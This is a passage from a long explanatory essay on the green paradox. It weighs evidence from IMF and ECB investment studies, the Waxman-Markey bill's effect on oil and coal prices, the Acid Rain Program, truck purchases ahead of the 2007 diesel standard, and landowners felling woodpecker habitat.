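Economists call the loss of projects like the platform the divestment effect. It works against the green paradox, and which is stronger depends heavily on how quickly a project earns back its cost compared with how soon the rule starts.

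In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023) modelled the two effects separately. Their first model has plenty of oil, but producing it takes equipment that wears out and is costly to replace quickly. They simulated announcing a 25 percent carbon tax five years before it started. Companies cut investment immediately. Output fell slowly as the equipment wore out, and the smaller supply raised the oil price until the tax started. Companies' profits also rose over those five years, because they spent less and sold at a higher price.

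In their other model, Hotelling's, owners have a fixed stock that would last 50 years without a tax. Announcing a tax makes extraction jump and the price fall. A longer delay before the tax starts makes the rush worse, but only up to a point. Beyond it, owners have already sold everything by the time the tax starts, and postponing the tax further lets them spread their sales over more years. Bogmans and colleagues believe nobody had noticed this before.

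The models give different predictions for the price of oil between the announcement and the tax. The price falls if owners rush to sell and rises if they cancel projects.

### Both effects in one model

Nico Bauer, Christophe McGlade, Jérôme Hilaire and Paul Ekins studied the two effects together in a 2018 article in *Nature Climate Change*. They used two large energy-economy models that divide the world into regions, and introduced carbon prices after delays of different lengths. The prices reached between $25 and $300 per tonne of CO2 by 2050, with $100 as the middle case, according to the UN climate secretariat's *Paris Agreement Triggers Divestment from Coal*.

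In nearly all these cases, emissions fell before the carbon price started. The main reason, the Green Fiscal Policy Network reports, was that investors pulled out of coal power plants, which, like the platform in the example, need many years to earn back their cost. In *Coal phase-out*, a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), Hilaire said that anticipation raised emissions only if the carbon price started very late, for example not before 2050, and at a very low level.

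In *Burn now or never?*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues report that the rush in these simulations comes straight after the announcement, while the divestment effect strengthens as the start date approaches. The rush therefore matters more when the wait is longer than about ten years and the policy is weak, so announcing a distant, modest carbon price helps least.

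The press release also lists what the result assumes. Governments can commit to strong policies years ahead, every region charges the same carbon price, and investors believe the governments and adjust their plans shrewdly. The assumption about belief may be the weakest. If the company with the platform gives the announced tax only an even chance, it expects an average of $8 million a year after year five, which makes the platform worth about $117 million, so the company builds it after all. In the original two-period market, an even chance of the tax only halved the rush. A whole industry would respond more smoothly than one platform, because it always has some barely profitable projects, and those are cancelled first. But if investors only half believe the promise, that could well weaken the divestment effect more than the rush.

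Bogmans and colleagues also object that Bauer's team chose the numbers in their models instead of estimating them from data, and that the models' complexity makes it hard to see what drives the result.

### A run and a reverse run

*A Run on Fossil Fuel?* (Barnett, 2024) examines a reason for holding back that doesn't depend on equipment. In its model of the world economy, a sudden shift away from fossil fuel could come in any year and becomes more likely as the planet warms, so burning more today tends to bring the shift sooner.

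The response depends on what kind of shift people expect. If they expect a technological breakthrough that makes clean energy much more useful, fossil fuel companies extract faster and fuel prices fall, which Barnett calls a run on fossil fuel. If they expect a heavy tax on emissions, he finds a reverse run, in which companies extract less and fuel prices rise. The tax would harm the economy, so there is a reason to postpone it by burning less, but there is no such reason to postpone a breakthrough that makes everyone richer. The share prices of fossil fuel companies fall in both cases.

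A reverse run, in which producers pump less to delay a climate law, is less plausible than a run. One company among thousands can't delay the law by itself, so it has no reason to hold back. Producers would have to act together, or be forced to. Barnett recognises this and also works through cases in which producers take only part of their effect on policy into account.

He then looked for the two patterns in the oil market. He listed events that made a shift more or less likely, such as the Paris Agreement of 2015, and built an index from how the shares of the most exposed industries reacted to each. He added this index to a statistical model of the world oil market. When a shift became more likely, oil production rose and the price fell, as in a run. The effect was statistically significant only for 2009 to 2019, when the American shale boom also raised output and lowered prices. Using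 share reactions to particular events helps to separate the two causes, but a single decade is a short record for that.

### What companies did after the Paris Agreement

Data on individual companies' spending should show which effect is stronger, but the two most detailed studies, from the IMF and the ECB, reach opposite conclusions from much the same data. Both use a measure of exposure to climate change from Zacharias Sautner and three colleagues, who used software to calculate the share of two-word phrases about climate change in transcripts of earnings calls. On these calls, managers present their results and answer analysts' questions.

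Bogmans and colleagues measured companies' exposure by counting only phrases about regulation, such as "carbon tax". Their sample included up to 117 listed oil and gas companies, which produce about 40 percent of the world's oil, and between 940 and 1,500 companies outside energy. A rise of one standard deviation in an oil company's exposure, a typical amount of variation between companies, went with about 3 percent less investment. Outside energy, the same rise went with 4.9 percent more investment, perhaps because those companies saw business opportunities in the energy transition. They estimated that the oil industry's investment was 6.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, by multiplying the estimated effect by the change in each oil company's exposure between 2015 and 2019 and adding up the results.

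Bogmans and colleagues also made a simpler comparison of oil and gas companies with all the others, before and after the Paris Agreement. Allowing for oil prices and the companies' finances, oil and gas companies invested 22.6 percent less after the agreement. The researchers call this an upper bound because the shale boom, which came at about the same time, may have lowered what companies expected to earn from oil in the long run.

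Adolfsen and colleagues compared fossil fuel companies only with each other. They split 103 listed companies into a more exposed half and a less exposed half, based on each company's average exposure from 2010 to 2015. After the agreement, investment by the more exposed companies rose about 30 percent relative to the less exposed ones. Where the researchers could separate spending on fossil fuel exploration from other spending, the relative increase was about 80 percent for exploration and zero for the rest. The more exposed companies also emitted more carbon for their size than before, compared with the others, so they were probably not spending the money on cleaner extraction. Adolfsen and colleagues interpret these results as a green paradox.

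| | Bogmans and colleagues | Adolfsen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Up to 117 in oil and gas, 940 to 1,500 outside energy | 103 in oil, gas, refining and coal |
| Years | 2012 to 2019 | 2010 to 2021 |
| Exposure | Talk of climate regulation, each year | All talk of climate change, average for 2010 to 2015 |
| Investment | Spending, allowing for company size | Spending divided by the previous year's property, plant and equipment |
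| Result | 6.5 percent lower because of climate policy | About 30 percent higher in exposed companies than in others |

The ECB study found "higher" investment only in the sense that companies more exposed to climate policy cut theirs less than others did, which removes part of the disagreement. Oil prices fell by about half after 2014, and both groups cut their investment. In one estimate, the less exposed companies halved their investment rate and the more exposed ones cut theirs by about a third. Adolfsen and colleagues attribute the general fall to cheap oil, arguing that if climate policy had caused it, the more exposed companies would have cut more.

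They attribute the rest of the disagreement to the IMF's comparison group. Cheap oil hurts oil companies and helps almost everyone who buys fuel, so a gap would have opened between oil companies and the rest of the economy even without the Paris Agreement. This is a good objection to the 22.6 percent figure, and Bogmans and colleagues concede much of it. It does little to undermine the 6.5 percent figure, which comes from an equation that includes a separate effect for oil and gas companies in each year and so removes anything that affected them all equally. The estimate therefore mostly compares oil companies that talked more about regulation with those that talked less, much as the ECB study does.

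The choice of years doesn't explain the conflict either. When Bogmans and colleagues extended their calculation to 2021, the fall grew to 12.7 percent. Adolfsen and colleagues also found their gap in the years before the pandemic.

A likelier explanation is that the two studies define an exposed company differently. Adolfsen and colleagues counted every kind of climate talk, because many companies never mentioned regulation in the early years. Big companies attract more analysts and get more questions about climate, so the typical exposed company had assets of about $27 billion, while the typical less exposed one had under $7 billion. The share prices of exposed companies also moved less with the price of oil. The gap may therefore partly show that large companies coped better with the oil crash. When Adolfsen and colleagues allowed companies of different sizes to follow different paths,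 the estimate fell only slightly, and allowing for sensitivity to oil prices did not reduce it at all. These checks are useful, but with 103 companies their margins of error are wide.

The ECB researchers followed each company over time and controlled for its lasting characteristics. The IMF researchers did not control for these, so a company that always invests little and always talks a lot about carbon taxes would pull their estimate down even if it never changed its plans. However, the IMF researchers measured exposure to policy, which is what the theory is about, while the ECB measure also includes talk of storms and solar panels.

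How the studies measure investment may also matter. A company that writes down the value of its fields after a price crash raises its ECB ratio the next year without spending more. If exposed companies wrote down more than others, some of the 30 percent comes from accounting rather than higher spending.

Adolfsen and colleagues also tested the timing by rerunning their comparison as if the Paris Agreement had come in 2012, 2013, 2014 or 2016. The gap was largest for the true year, as they expected, but it was positive and statistically significant for all of them. Some of this was bound to happen, because the years after 2012 include the years after 2015. Still, the estimates for the different dates lie within one standard error of each other, so the test cannot show that the agreement, rather than something else in those years, caused the gap. The IMF study also did not find that companies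 reacted more strongly to talk of regulation after the agreement than before it.

Europe is a better test because climate promises are more credible there than in North America. If companies were rushing, exposed European ones should have rushed more. The ECB estimate for Europe is about twice as large, but the difference is not statistically significant. The IMF researchers found that investment fell most at European companies because their exposure to climate policy rose the most.

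Companies may also respond differently to different policies, so a study that averages over all climate talk could find that investment rises or falls. Le Lann (2026), in *Climate policies and the extractive investments of oil and gas firms*, matched the tightening of particular policies to where companies own their fields. Companies with fields at home invested more in extraction over the long run when subsidies for renewable energy became stronger. Domestic European companies made sharp, lasting cuts to investment when their governments committed to phasing out oil and gas heating. International companies from Europe and North America also cut back when carbon pricing became stricter, but only briefly, which Le Lann attributes to managers using too low a carbon price in their internal planning.

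That pattern looks plausible given the theory. A subsidy makes a rival to oil cheaper without charging anyone for carbon. In the two-period market, a cheap substitute brought more extraction forward than a tax that would have cost owners the same amount under their old extraction plan. Barnett's model likewise has a run when people expect better clean technology and a reverse run when they expect a tax. Le Lann's findings help explain how the IMF and ECB estimates could both be partly right, but they don't show that differences in policy caused the estimates to conflict.

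Uncertainty about policy seems to push companies towards cutting investment. In the IMF study, a typical rise in uncertainty about climate rules lowered an oil company's investment by about 4 percent after the Paris Agreement, more than exposure itself did. Before the agreement, uncertainty had, if anything, gone with slightly more investment. Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, built an index from American newspaper coverage and found that higher uncertainty lowers economic output and emissions and raises commodity prices. Investment and research spending fell most in the companies with the greatest exposure to climate change. The divestment effect predicts lower emissions and higher prices, but Barnett found the reverse for the oil market. Barnett's index, however, tracks how likely a shift away from fossil fuel has become,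 and an event can make a shift more likely while leaving people less uncertain about it.

The IMF and ECB figures make a general rush by listed companies unlikely. In the ECB sample, even the exposed companies cut back. The IMF estimates that policy has a small effect compared with the oil price, and that halving the price lowers oil companies' investment by about 20 percent relative to other companies. However, both studies measure spending, while the green paradox is about extraction. A company can spend less and still pump more for a few years if rigs become cheaper, as they tend to when the oil price falls.

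Both also leave out most of the owners with the largest rents to protect. Only two of the IMF's 117 companies are from the Middle East and North Africa, where Sinn put the cost of a barrel at $1 to $1.50. A Gulf state with oil that cheap can justify another well without a 20-year payback. It also doesn't hold earnings calls, so data from those calls leaves it out.

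## Evidence from fuel prices when climate laws were expected

Gulf states sell their oil on the same world market as ExxonMobil, so the oil price reflects what all owners do, and a rush to sell early should lower it. Prices also respond to news within a day, while companies take months to change their investment plans.

It is hard to know what fuel owners expected, and when, because nobody records their expectations. The date a law passes is a poor guide because traders usually know the result of a vote in advance. The oil price may be the same the day before a vote and the day after, even if the law had lowered it by several percent over the previous months. Over longer periods, recessions, wars and new oil fields also affect the price.

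Norman and Schlenker point out that a climate bill may pass more easily when fuel is cheap, so low prices could lead to the law rather than result from it. Gavriilidis and colleagues add that climate news often comes out at the same time as other political news. Their example is the 2025 American law that repealed many of the energy tax provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's main climate law. The 2025 law also changed taxes and spending across the economy, so a price change after it passed could have many causes.

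### The bill that nearly passed

Economists' best test is the Waxman-Markey bill, whose 2050 limit was the earlier example of a distant cap. Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, two members of the House of Representatives, published a draft in March 2009, and the House passed the bill on 26 June. It would have set up a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The Senate worked on a similar bill for a year and then abandoned it.

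The bill suits the purpose because it was the only serious climate proposal Congress considered at the time (Meng 2016, *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost*). Its limits were also strict. The industries it covered would eventually have produced 85 percent of the country's greenhouse gases, and they would have had to cut their emissions to 83 percent of the 2005 level by 2020 and 58 percent by 2030, on the way to the limit for 2050. The House version would have started in 2012 and the Senate version in 2013, which left owners several years to sell fuel without a limit.

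Meng also estimated the permit price investors expected. The bill promised free permits to manufacturers in industries that spent more than 5 percent of the value of their output on energy, so he compared the share prices of companies just above and just below that threshold. The gap implied a price of $5 to $19 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2015.

### A senator leaves the talks

In *Green Expectations*, Lemoine (2013) looked for a change in the bill's chances that surprised even insiders. Republican senator Lindsey Graham had been writing the Senate version with Democrats, who planned to unveil it on Monday 26 April 2010, but he withdrew the weekend before.

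If the prospect of a carbon price had been making coal cheaper, coal prices should have risen when that prospect collapsed, and they did. Lemoine estimates that the price of coal for future delivery rose by $1.30 per short ton (907 kilograms). Burning a short ton releases a little over two tons of carbon dioxide, so until that weekend the expected law had worked like a subsidy of about $0.60 for each ton of carbon dioxide from coal. Lemoine calls this a lower bound because the bill had never been certain to pass, and his figure reflects only the drop in its chances when Graham withdrew. Even this lower bound is 3 to 12 percent of the permit price, depending on which price in Meng's range is used.

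In his model, companies mine the cheapest seams first, so each ton they mine today makes later coal more expensive to extract. This gives them a reason to hold some cheap coal back. A future tax means they will mine less later, which weakens that reason, so they mine more now. His explanation does not depend on coal running out. At the 2011 rate of use, the world's proven coal reserves would have lasted 112 years, compared with 54 for oil.

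A carbon price would also have affected natural gas, which emits less carbon than coal and can replace it in power stations. Before the tax starts, cheap coal displaces some gas, and gas owners may save their gas for the years when the tax makes it attractive. Lemoine shows that an expected tax can lower emissions before it starts, or raise them in total, only if it reduces gas use before it starts. Gas futures did not move after Graham's departure as they would have if the bill had been reducing gas use. Lemoine concludes that the bill was raising emissions while Congress debated it, but would have lowered them in total if it had passed.

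The bill failed, so no carbon price made up for the extra emissions. Lemoine therefore thinks that the attempt to pass a climate law probably raised total emissions slightly. In his model, this increase is partly offset because mining coal early makes the remaining coal more expensive, which slightly reduces later mining. The version published in 2017, *Green expectations*, estimates the extra emissions up to April 2010 at over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, about 0.2 percent of annual US emissions. It also suggests that coal prices rose because people stored more coal, which makes sense if they had just learned that it would keep its value.

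All of this evidence comes from one weekend, shortly after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April and caused one of the worst oil spills in American history. Norman and Schlenker argue that the spill's effect on fuel prices is hard to separate from Graham's. The spill probably affected the price of coal less than that of oil, because coal mostly goes to power stations and oil to transport. However, the Gulf also produces gas, and Lemoine's conclusion about emissions depends on gas. If traders expected the government to restrict drilling there, gas prices would have risen for reasons unrelated to the climate bill.

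Norman and Schlenker also doubt that the market learned the news on the Monday. Senate leaders had announced the previous Thursday that they would take up an immigration bill, which led Graham to leave. On Intrade, a betting site, the odds of a climate law fell by about 5 points on Saturday and 5 more on Sunday, then recovered almost 5 on Monday.

Those odds create another problem for Lemoine's estimate. If a 10-point fall in the odds added $1.30 to the price of coal, then certainty that the bill would pass would have lowered the price by $13. Norman and Schlenker estimated that certainty would have lowered it by only 1 to 5.5 percent, and most of their estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For $13 to be 5.5 percent of the price, coal would have had to cost more than $230 a ton, several times its actual price. Either Graham's exit changed traders' expectations far more than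 it changed the betting odds, or something else raised the price of coal that weekend.

Lemoine would choose the first explanation. He avoided betting odds because few people traded on the site and bettors might have been reacting to fuel and share prices, so the odds could partly result from the prices they were meant to explain.

### Betting odds and the price of oil

Norman and Schlenker accepted these risks to use many days instead of one. The Intrade contract paid a dollar if the United States established a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010, so a price of 40 cents meant bettors put the chance at about 40 percent. The price peaked at 57 cents when the House passed the bill. It rose by 10 cents when some Republican senators, including Graham, backed the Senate's version.

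They compared daily changes in these odds with daily changes in oil futures prices over 420 trading days between May 2009 and December 2010. A futures contract fixes a price today for oil delivered later. They used 24 contracts, for delivery between one month and two years ahead, and adjusted for each day's movement in the American stock market, since good economic news raises the price of oil.

Raising the odds of a law from zero to certainty lowered the price of oil futures by 3.44 percent. An effect this small is hard to detect because, at $70 a barrel, a 5-percentage-point rise in the odds would lower the price by 12 cents, while oil often moves by a dollar or more in a day. The standard error is 1.87 percentage points, so the 95 percent range runs from a fall of about 7 percent to a tiny rise.

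They then asked whether the effect was larger on days when the odds moved a lot. Such days are more informative, because most small movements came from a handful of trades. (On days with any trading, the typical number of contracts sold was 12.)

| Change in the odds | Days | Effect of certain passage, using only these days | Effect of certain passage, using all days for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
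| Any | 420 | −3.4% | −3.4% |
| At least 1 point | 118 | −3.7% | −3.5% |
| At least 3 points | 56 | −3.9% | −3.8% |
| At least 4 points | 38 | −6.8% | −4.5% |
| At least 5 points | 26 | −7.1% | −4.0% |

The last column gives a steadier and more believable estimate of around 4 percent, using all 420 days of data to work out how oil normally moves with the stock market. The effect seems to double in the third column, but those estimates use only a few weeks of data for this. Rises and falls in the odds moved the price by similar amounts in opposite directions.

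### Could cheap oil have helped the bill?

Fuel prices may influence climate votes. *Who Governs Climate Change?* (2025) finds that House members whose districts had more carbon-intensive companies were less likely to vote for the Waxman-Markey bill. A fall in oil prices could raise the bill's odds of passing if it weakened such companies or eased voters' worries about petrol prices.

Daily data rule out much of this, because a voting coalition takes longer than a day to form. Norman and Schlenker collected news stories for the 26 days on which the odds moved by 5 points or more. The odds mostly rose when sponsors spoke up for the bill and fell when opponents attacked it. The negotiations behind these statements had been scheduled days or weeks ahead, so the day's oil price could not have determined their timing. A detailed New Yorker account of how the coalition fell apart never mentions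 oil prices.

They also tested whether cheap oil helped the bill a day later, by comparing each day's oil price with the next day's change in the odds. The effect was small and statistically insignificant. This check would miss bettors who reacted to the oil price within hours, which was one of Lemoine's concerns.

Oil's price could also have fallen without any owner selling early, if traders expected the law to slow the economy and lower demand for oil. In that case copper should have fallen too, because its price is as sensitive to the stock market as oil's. Norman and Schlenker found no significant response in copper, aluminium or steel, but their estimate for copper, a fall of 1.6 percent with a standard error of 2.4, is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as oil's. Their result for oil stayed the same when they allowed for changes in what investors expected the stock market to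 do over the following eight months.

### Distant contracts and shrinking stocks

Changes in the odds of a climate law also had an unusual effect on fuel prices, moving distant contracts if anything more than near ones. A pipeline failure or a cold winter moves today's price a lot but the price for delivery in two years very little. Between 1990 and 2022, only 13 percent of a typical daily change in the oil price carried over to the 24-month contract.

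A cap that starts in several years should lower prices for the whole period before it. Norman and Schlenker think the effect grows over the first two years because extra oil has to come from new wells, as Anderson and colleagues found in Texas.

Storing oil pays less if the price for later delivery falls by more than today's price. Using weekly US data, Norman and Schlenker estimated that oil in storage would have fallen by about 5 percent if the climate bill had been certain to pass. In an ordinary slump, storage rises as oil gets cheaper, because refineries buy less while the wells keep running. The estimate comes from only 85 weeks and is about as imprecise as the main result, but it is useful because the two explanations for cheaper oil, an expected climate law and a slump, predict opposite changes in storage.

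They make a weaker argument from the period as a whole. While Congress was debating the bill, 58 percent of a daily change in the oil price reached the 24-month contract, which they regard as a sign that climate policy was moving the market. But the world economy's recovery from the financial crisis also changed expectations of long-term oil demand.

### Two court cases and forty years of news

Norman and Schlenker used two court cases as a check that didn't rely on betting odds. On 24 June 2015, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, a Dutch court surprised most lawyers by ordering the government to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by 2020. Oil futures ended the day between 0.55 and 0.9 percent lower than expected from the stock market's movement. The other case, *Massachusetts v. EPA*, concerned whether the American environmental regulator could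 limit carbon dioxide from cars. On 6 December 2006, newspapers reported that Anthony Kennedy, the Supreme Court's deciding vote, seemed to side with the states that wanted limits. Oil futures fell about 0.5 percent more than expected.

Norman and Schlenker call both falls statistically significant, but I would not, because a single day gives the method little evidence and the oil price moves by half a percent on most days. The size of the Dutch effect is also hard to believe. The Netherlands burns a tiny share of the world's oil, so traders would have had to think that other countries would follow. Norman and Schlenker calculate that, for the fall to match the Waxman-Markey estimates, the ruling must have raised the chance of equally strict limits elsewhere by 12 to 20 percentage points, an unlikely effect for one lower-court ruling to have in a day.

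Norman and Schlenker also compared monthly oil prices with how much American newspapers wrote about climate policy between 1981 and 2019. When coverage of international climate talks rose by a typical amount, oil prices were about 0.8 percent lower. In the May 2024 version of their paper, they reported that coverage of renewable energy policy raised oil prices significantly, and suggested that oil owners saw subsidies for wind and solar power as a replacement for stricter laws. In the December 2024 version, they found no significant effect. The earlier result deserves little weight because it disappeared between drafts, but the explanation may still be right for some countries.

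These results all concern laws that people expected. A carbon price already in force should raise energy prices for users. *The Unequal Economic Consequences of Carbon Pricing* (Känzig, 2023) finds this in the European Union's carbon market, where energy prices rose and emissions fell when regulators announced tighter rules.

### From a lower price to more emissions

None of this evidence measures emissions directly. Norman and Schlenker estimate the change in oil use by multiplying their 3.44 percent price effect by a price elasticity of 0.6, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. They conclude that passing the bill would have raised world oil use by 2 percent in the years before the cap. The May 2024 version of their paper gave a range of 2 to 4 percent, and the abstract of a December 2025 talk on the paper still gave that range.

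The figure of 0.6 is for the long run, when people have had time to buy bigger cars and move further from work. Norman and Schlenker use the short-run figure, 0.26, to calculate that the debate alone caused people to burn an extra 8 to 10 million tons of oil, about one day of world consumption. With the same figure, if passage had been certain, oil use would have risen by only 0.9 percent at first, and by 2 percent only after several years.

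The Acid Rain Program shows what can happen when buyers cannot respond. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that capped emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, from a group of coal-fired power plants. The cap started in 1995, so the plants had more than four years to burn cheap, high-sulphur coal, and mine owners had a strong incentive to sell it to them.

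Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf compared these plants with others that already had sulphur limits, and summarised the results for VoxEU. After the law, the price of coal fell by about 9 percent and the price gap between clean and high-sulphur coal widened by 40 percent, as the green paradox predicts. But the plants as a group did not burn more coal. Only those that bought much of their coal on the open market, instead of under long-term contracts, burned more. The plants also bought coal with less sulphur than before, especially in states where regulators had to approve in advance each plant's plan for meeting the cap.

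The three economists give several reasons. Many plants had contracts that fixed what they would buy. People do not use much more electricity when it gets cheaper, and most plants were already running close to capacity. Building a new plant takes years, and local pollution rules may forbid it. In *Going Full Circle* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2013), they use a model much like Norman and Schlenker's to show that the early rise in extraction is smaller when buyers respond less to price. If buyers do not respond at all, an expected cap makes fuel owners poorer but does not change emissions.

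Like Lemoine's study, this one relies on comparing the periods before and after a single event. Norman and Schlenker object that a law against coal is easier to pass when coal is already declining, in which case part of the 9 percent would have happened anyway. The finding that coal use did not rise is less exposed to this problem because it comes from comparing two groups of plants.

The limits on American power stations kept them from burning much more coal, but a steelworks or power company in a country without such rules might have burned more. Di Maria and colleagues consider this the larger danger, and they seem to be right about oil, which tankers can carry anywhere.

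In a 2014 study of biofuels, which Norman and Schlenker describe briefly, Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas, Ngo Van Long (Sinn's co-author from 1985) and Hang To looked directly at the quantity of oil. American subsidies made biofuel cheaper, so biofuel works like the clean substitute in the theory. Grafton and his colleagues used annual biofuel production as a measure of the subsidies, and found that when it rose, oil production rose too. This fits the green paradox, but Norman and Schlenker point out that governments may find it easier to subsidise fuel when demand for fuel is high, and high demand would raise the production of both.

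Even a reliable estimate of the early rise in oil use would be of little help in estimating total use over time. Oil futures trade in quantity only about two years ahead, and an offshore platform that a company cancels today would have taken longer than that to start producing. Norman and Schlenker compare their results with a 2024 model by the economist Ryan Kellogg, in which world demand for oil grows until 2030 and then falls to zero over 75 years. Oil gets cheaper at first in his model too, but companies later stop drilling because new wells are no longer profitable, and some of the oil stays in the ground. If 15 percent of demand survives, for example from aircraft and plastics, or if the decline takes 100 years, companies extract nearly all of the oil.

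## Rushes before other rules: trucks, habitat, boilers, refrigerants and nuclear tests

An announced tax can raise emissions before it starts, even when fuel is so plentiful that its owners have no scarcity rent to protect by selling early. Smulders, Tsur and Zemel (2012) showed this in *Announcing climate policy*, using a model in which households anticipate the tax.

In the model, fossil energy costs the same per unit however much people have already burned, which is roughly true of coal. The government announces a carbon tax that will start some years later. Households know that more expensive energy will reduce the economy's output from then on. To avoid a sudden drop in living standards, they spend less now and save more. Their savings pay for machines and buildings, which run on fossil energy until the tax starts because it is still the cheapest.

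The size of the effect depends on how much energy use rises with capital. In the model, output is φ × k^α × x^γ, where *k* is capital, *x* is energy and the other letters are constants. Companies buy energy until the last unit earns what it costs, so energy use is proportional to k^(α/(1−γ)). With invented but not unusual values of 0.3 for α and 0.05 for γ, the exponent is about 0.32. If the extra saving has made the capital stock 3 percent larger by the time the tax starts, companies will be burning nearly 1 percent more fossil fuel than without the announcement.

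Smulders and colleagues' result requires that the exponent, multiplied by a measure of how readily people shift their spending from one year to another, stay below 1. In the example, the result would fail only if that measure exceeded 3, and economists typically estimate it at less than 1. Above 3, people would spend the money at once instead, because the tax lowers what savings will earn. If the start date is uncertain and the tax has a fixed chance of starting each year, households still save more, though less than they would if it started immediately.

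The proof shows the direction of the effect but not its size. It also leaves out the strongest force on the other side. Fossil energy in the model needs no investment, so investors cannot cancel coal power stations, as they did in the simulations by Bauer's team. Still, the model shows that people can rush even if they own no stock of fuel. They only need to be able to do something today that a rule will make more expensive or impossible later. Haulage companies, forest owners, householders and weapons laboratories have all been in that position.

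### Trucks before the 2007 engine standard

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set new pollution limits for heavy diesel engines, starting with model year 2007. It cut the limit for soot by 90 percent and the limit for nitrogen oxides by more than 90 percent. EPA expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and analysts talked of surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on vehicles that could cost well over $100,000. The industry had years of notice, and FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not* (2005) predicted a jump in sales before the changeover and an equally sharp drop after it.

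The best-known estimate of that jump comes from *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018). The paper compares monthly American sales of the heaviest class of freight truck from 1991 to 2015 with sales predicted from the oil price, the size of the economy, the calendar year and the season. In the seven months before the standard took effect, companies bought 31,164 more trucks than predicted, or about 4,450 a month, nearly a third of average monthly sales. In the seven months after, sales fell short by a similar amount. The difference between the rise and the fall is not statistically significant, so buyers seem to have moved their purchases earlier without buying more trucks overall.

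Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins explain the motive through freight rates. Once new trucks cost more, freight rates have to rise before anyone will buy one, and companies that already own cheaper trucks profit from the increase. They therefore buy early, until so many trucks are competing for loads that low rates before the change cancel the gain after it. The low rates also push the oldest and dirtiest trucks off the road sooner, which partly makes up for the rush.

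The published estimate of 31,164 trucks is uncertain, and more likely too low than too high. The working paper's estimates imply totals between about 11,000 and 44,000 if the rush lasted four, five, six or eight months instead of seven. The start date is also doubtful, since the two economists place the start of the standard in July 2007, while the trade press gave January. Their method allows each calendar year its own average, so it would treat a rush that raised sales throughout 2006 as an ordinary good year. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reported signs of such a rush, with many buyers moving purchases from 2007 to 2006 and dealers stocking up on trucks with the old engines. Analysts at the time put the total at around 55,000. A survey cited by NADA, the American dealers' lobby, put it at 104,077, though dealers who dislike such standards have a reason to prefer a high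 number.

An earlier round of limits had the same effect. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production in the United States and Canada rose 20 to 23 percent in the six months before the compliance date.

There is evidence that truck sales rose before new standards, though some people deny it. ERM (2022), a consultancy, compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, and found no sign that rushes had affected jobs in truck manufacturing around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. But employment is weak evidence about sales, since a factory can build more trucks with overtime. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022), Kenny Vieth of the market analysts ACT Research called the claim of no evidence nonsense. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had also considered comparing truck sales with car sales, but decided against it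 because oil prices and the economy affect car buyers differently.

The harm from the rush was far smaller than the rule's expected benefits. The trucks that companies bought early did up to $118 million of environmental damage over their lifetimes. EPA expected the standard to prevent some 8,300 deaths a year in the long run. Even at $1 million per life, far below the figure American regulators use, one year of that benefit is worth 70 times the damage. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compared EPA's assumptions with what had happened by 2022 and found that the agency had underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. That error is small next to the annual cut of 2.6 million tons that EPA had promised, even if the rush caused all of it.

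### Cutting the forest before the woodpecker comes

The American Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids a landowner to damage the habitat of a protected animal that lives on his land. If no such animal lives there, he may do as he likes with the same kind of habitat, so the rule has no set start date for him to prepare for.

The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in the pine forests of the American South. It usually nests in trees over 70 years old and will fly up to 15 miles to find a new home. A 1985 federal plan required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and giving up the timber on 200 acres cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000. An owner with woodpeckers a few miles away therefore risked losing the use of his timber, much as Sinn's sheikh might lose his oil field in any year. He could legally avoid this by felling the pines before they were old enough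 to attract the birds.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners did this in North Carolina. Owners had felled 385 of 1,199 forest plots between government surveys in 1984 and 1990. Lueck and Michael checked whether plots with more woodpecker colonies nearby were more likely to be felled, allowing for the age, species and value of the trees and the quality of the land. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 percent chance of being cut if there were no colonies within 15 miles. The chance rose to 50.9 percent with 171 colonies within that distance, the average in the region where the birds were most common.

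Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger. Lueck and Michael doubt that every owner cut three years early. They think it more likely that a few changed their plans drastically, like Ben Cone, a landowner famous for his fight with the wildlife agency, who cut his pines at 40 years instead of 80.

The statistical evidence is moderate. The effect is significant for colonies within 10 or 15 miles but not for those within 5, which is odd because owners should worry most about the nearest birds. Lueck and Michael suggest that some owners within 5 miles already had woodpeckers and could not legally cut their trees. That would hide part of the effect, but their data do not identify such plots.

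Lueck and Michael estimate that owners cut between 5,000 and 15,000 extra acres of mature pine over the six years, enough for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies under ideal conditions. For comparison, private land in the state's main woodpecker region held 84 colonies in the early 1980s. The law also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from felling, and nobody knows how much forest that saved, so it is still unclear whether the law did the bird more harm than good. Lueck and Michael conclude only that it did little to increase the bird's habitat in those years.

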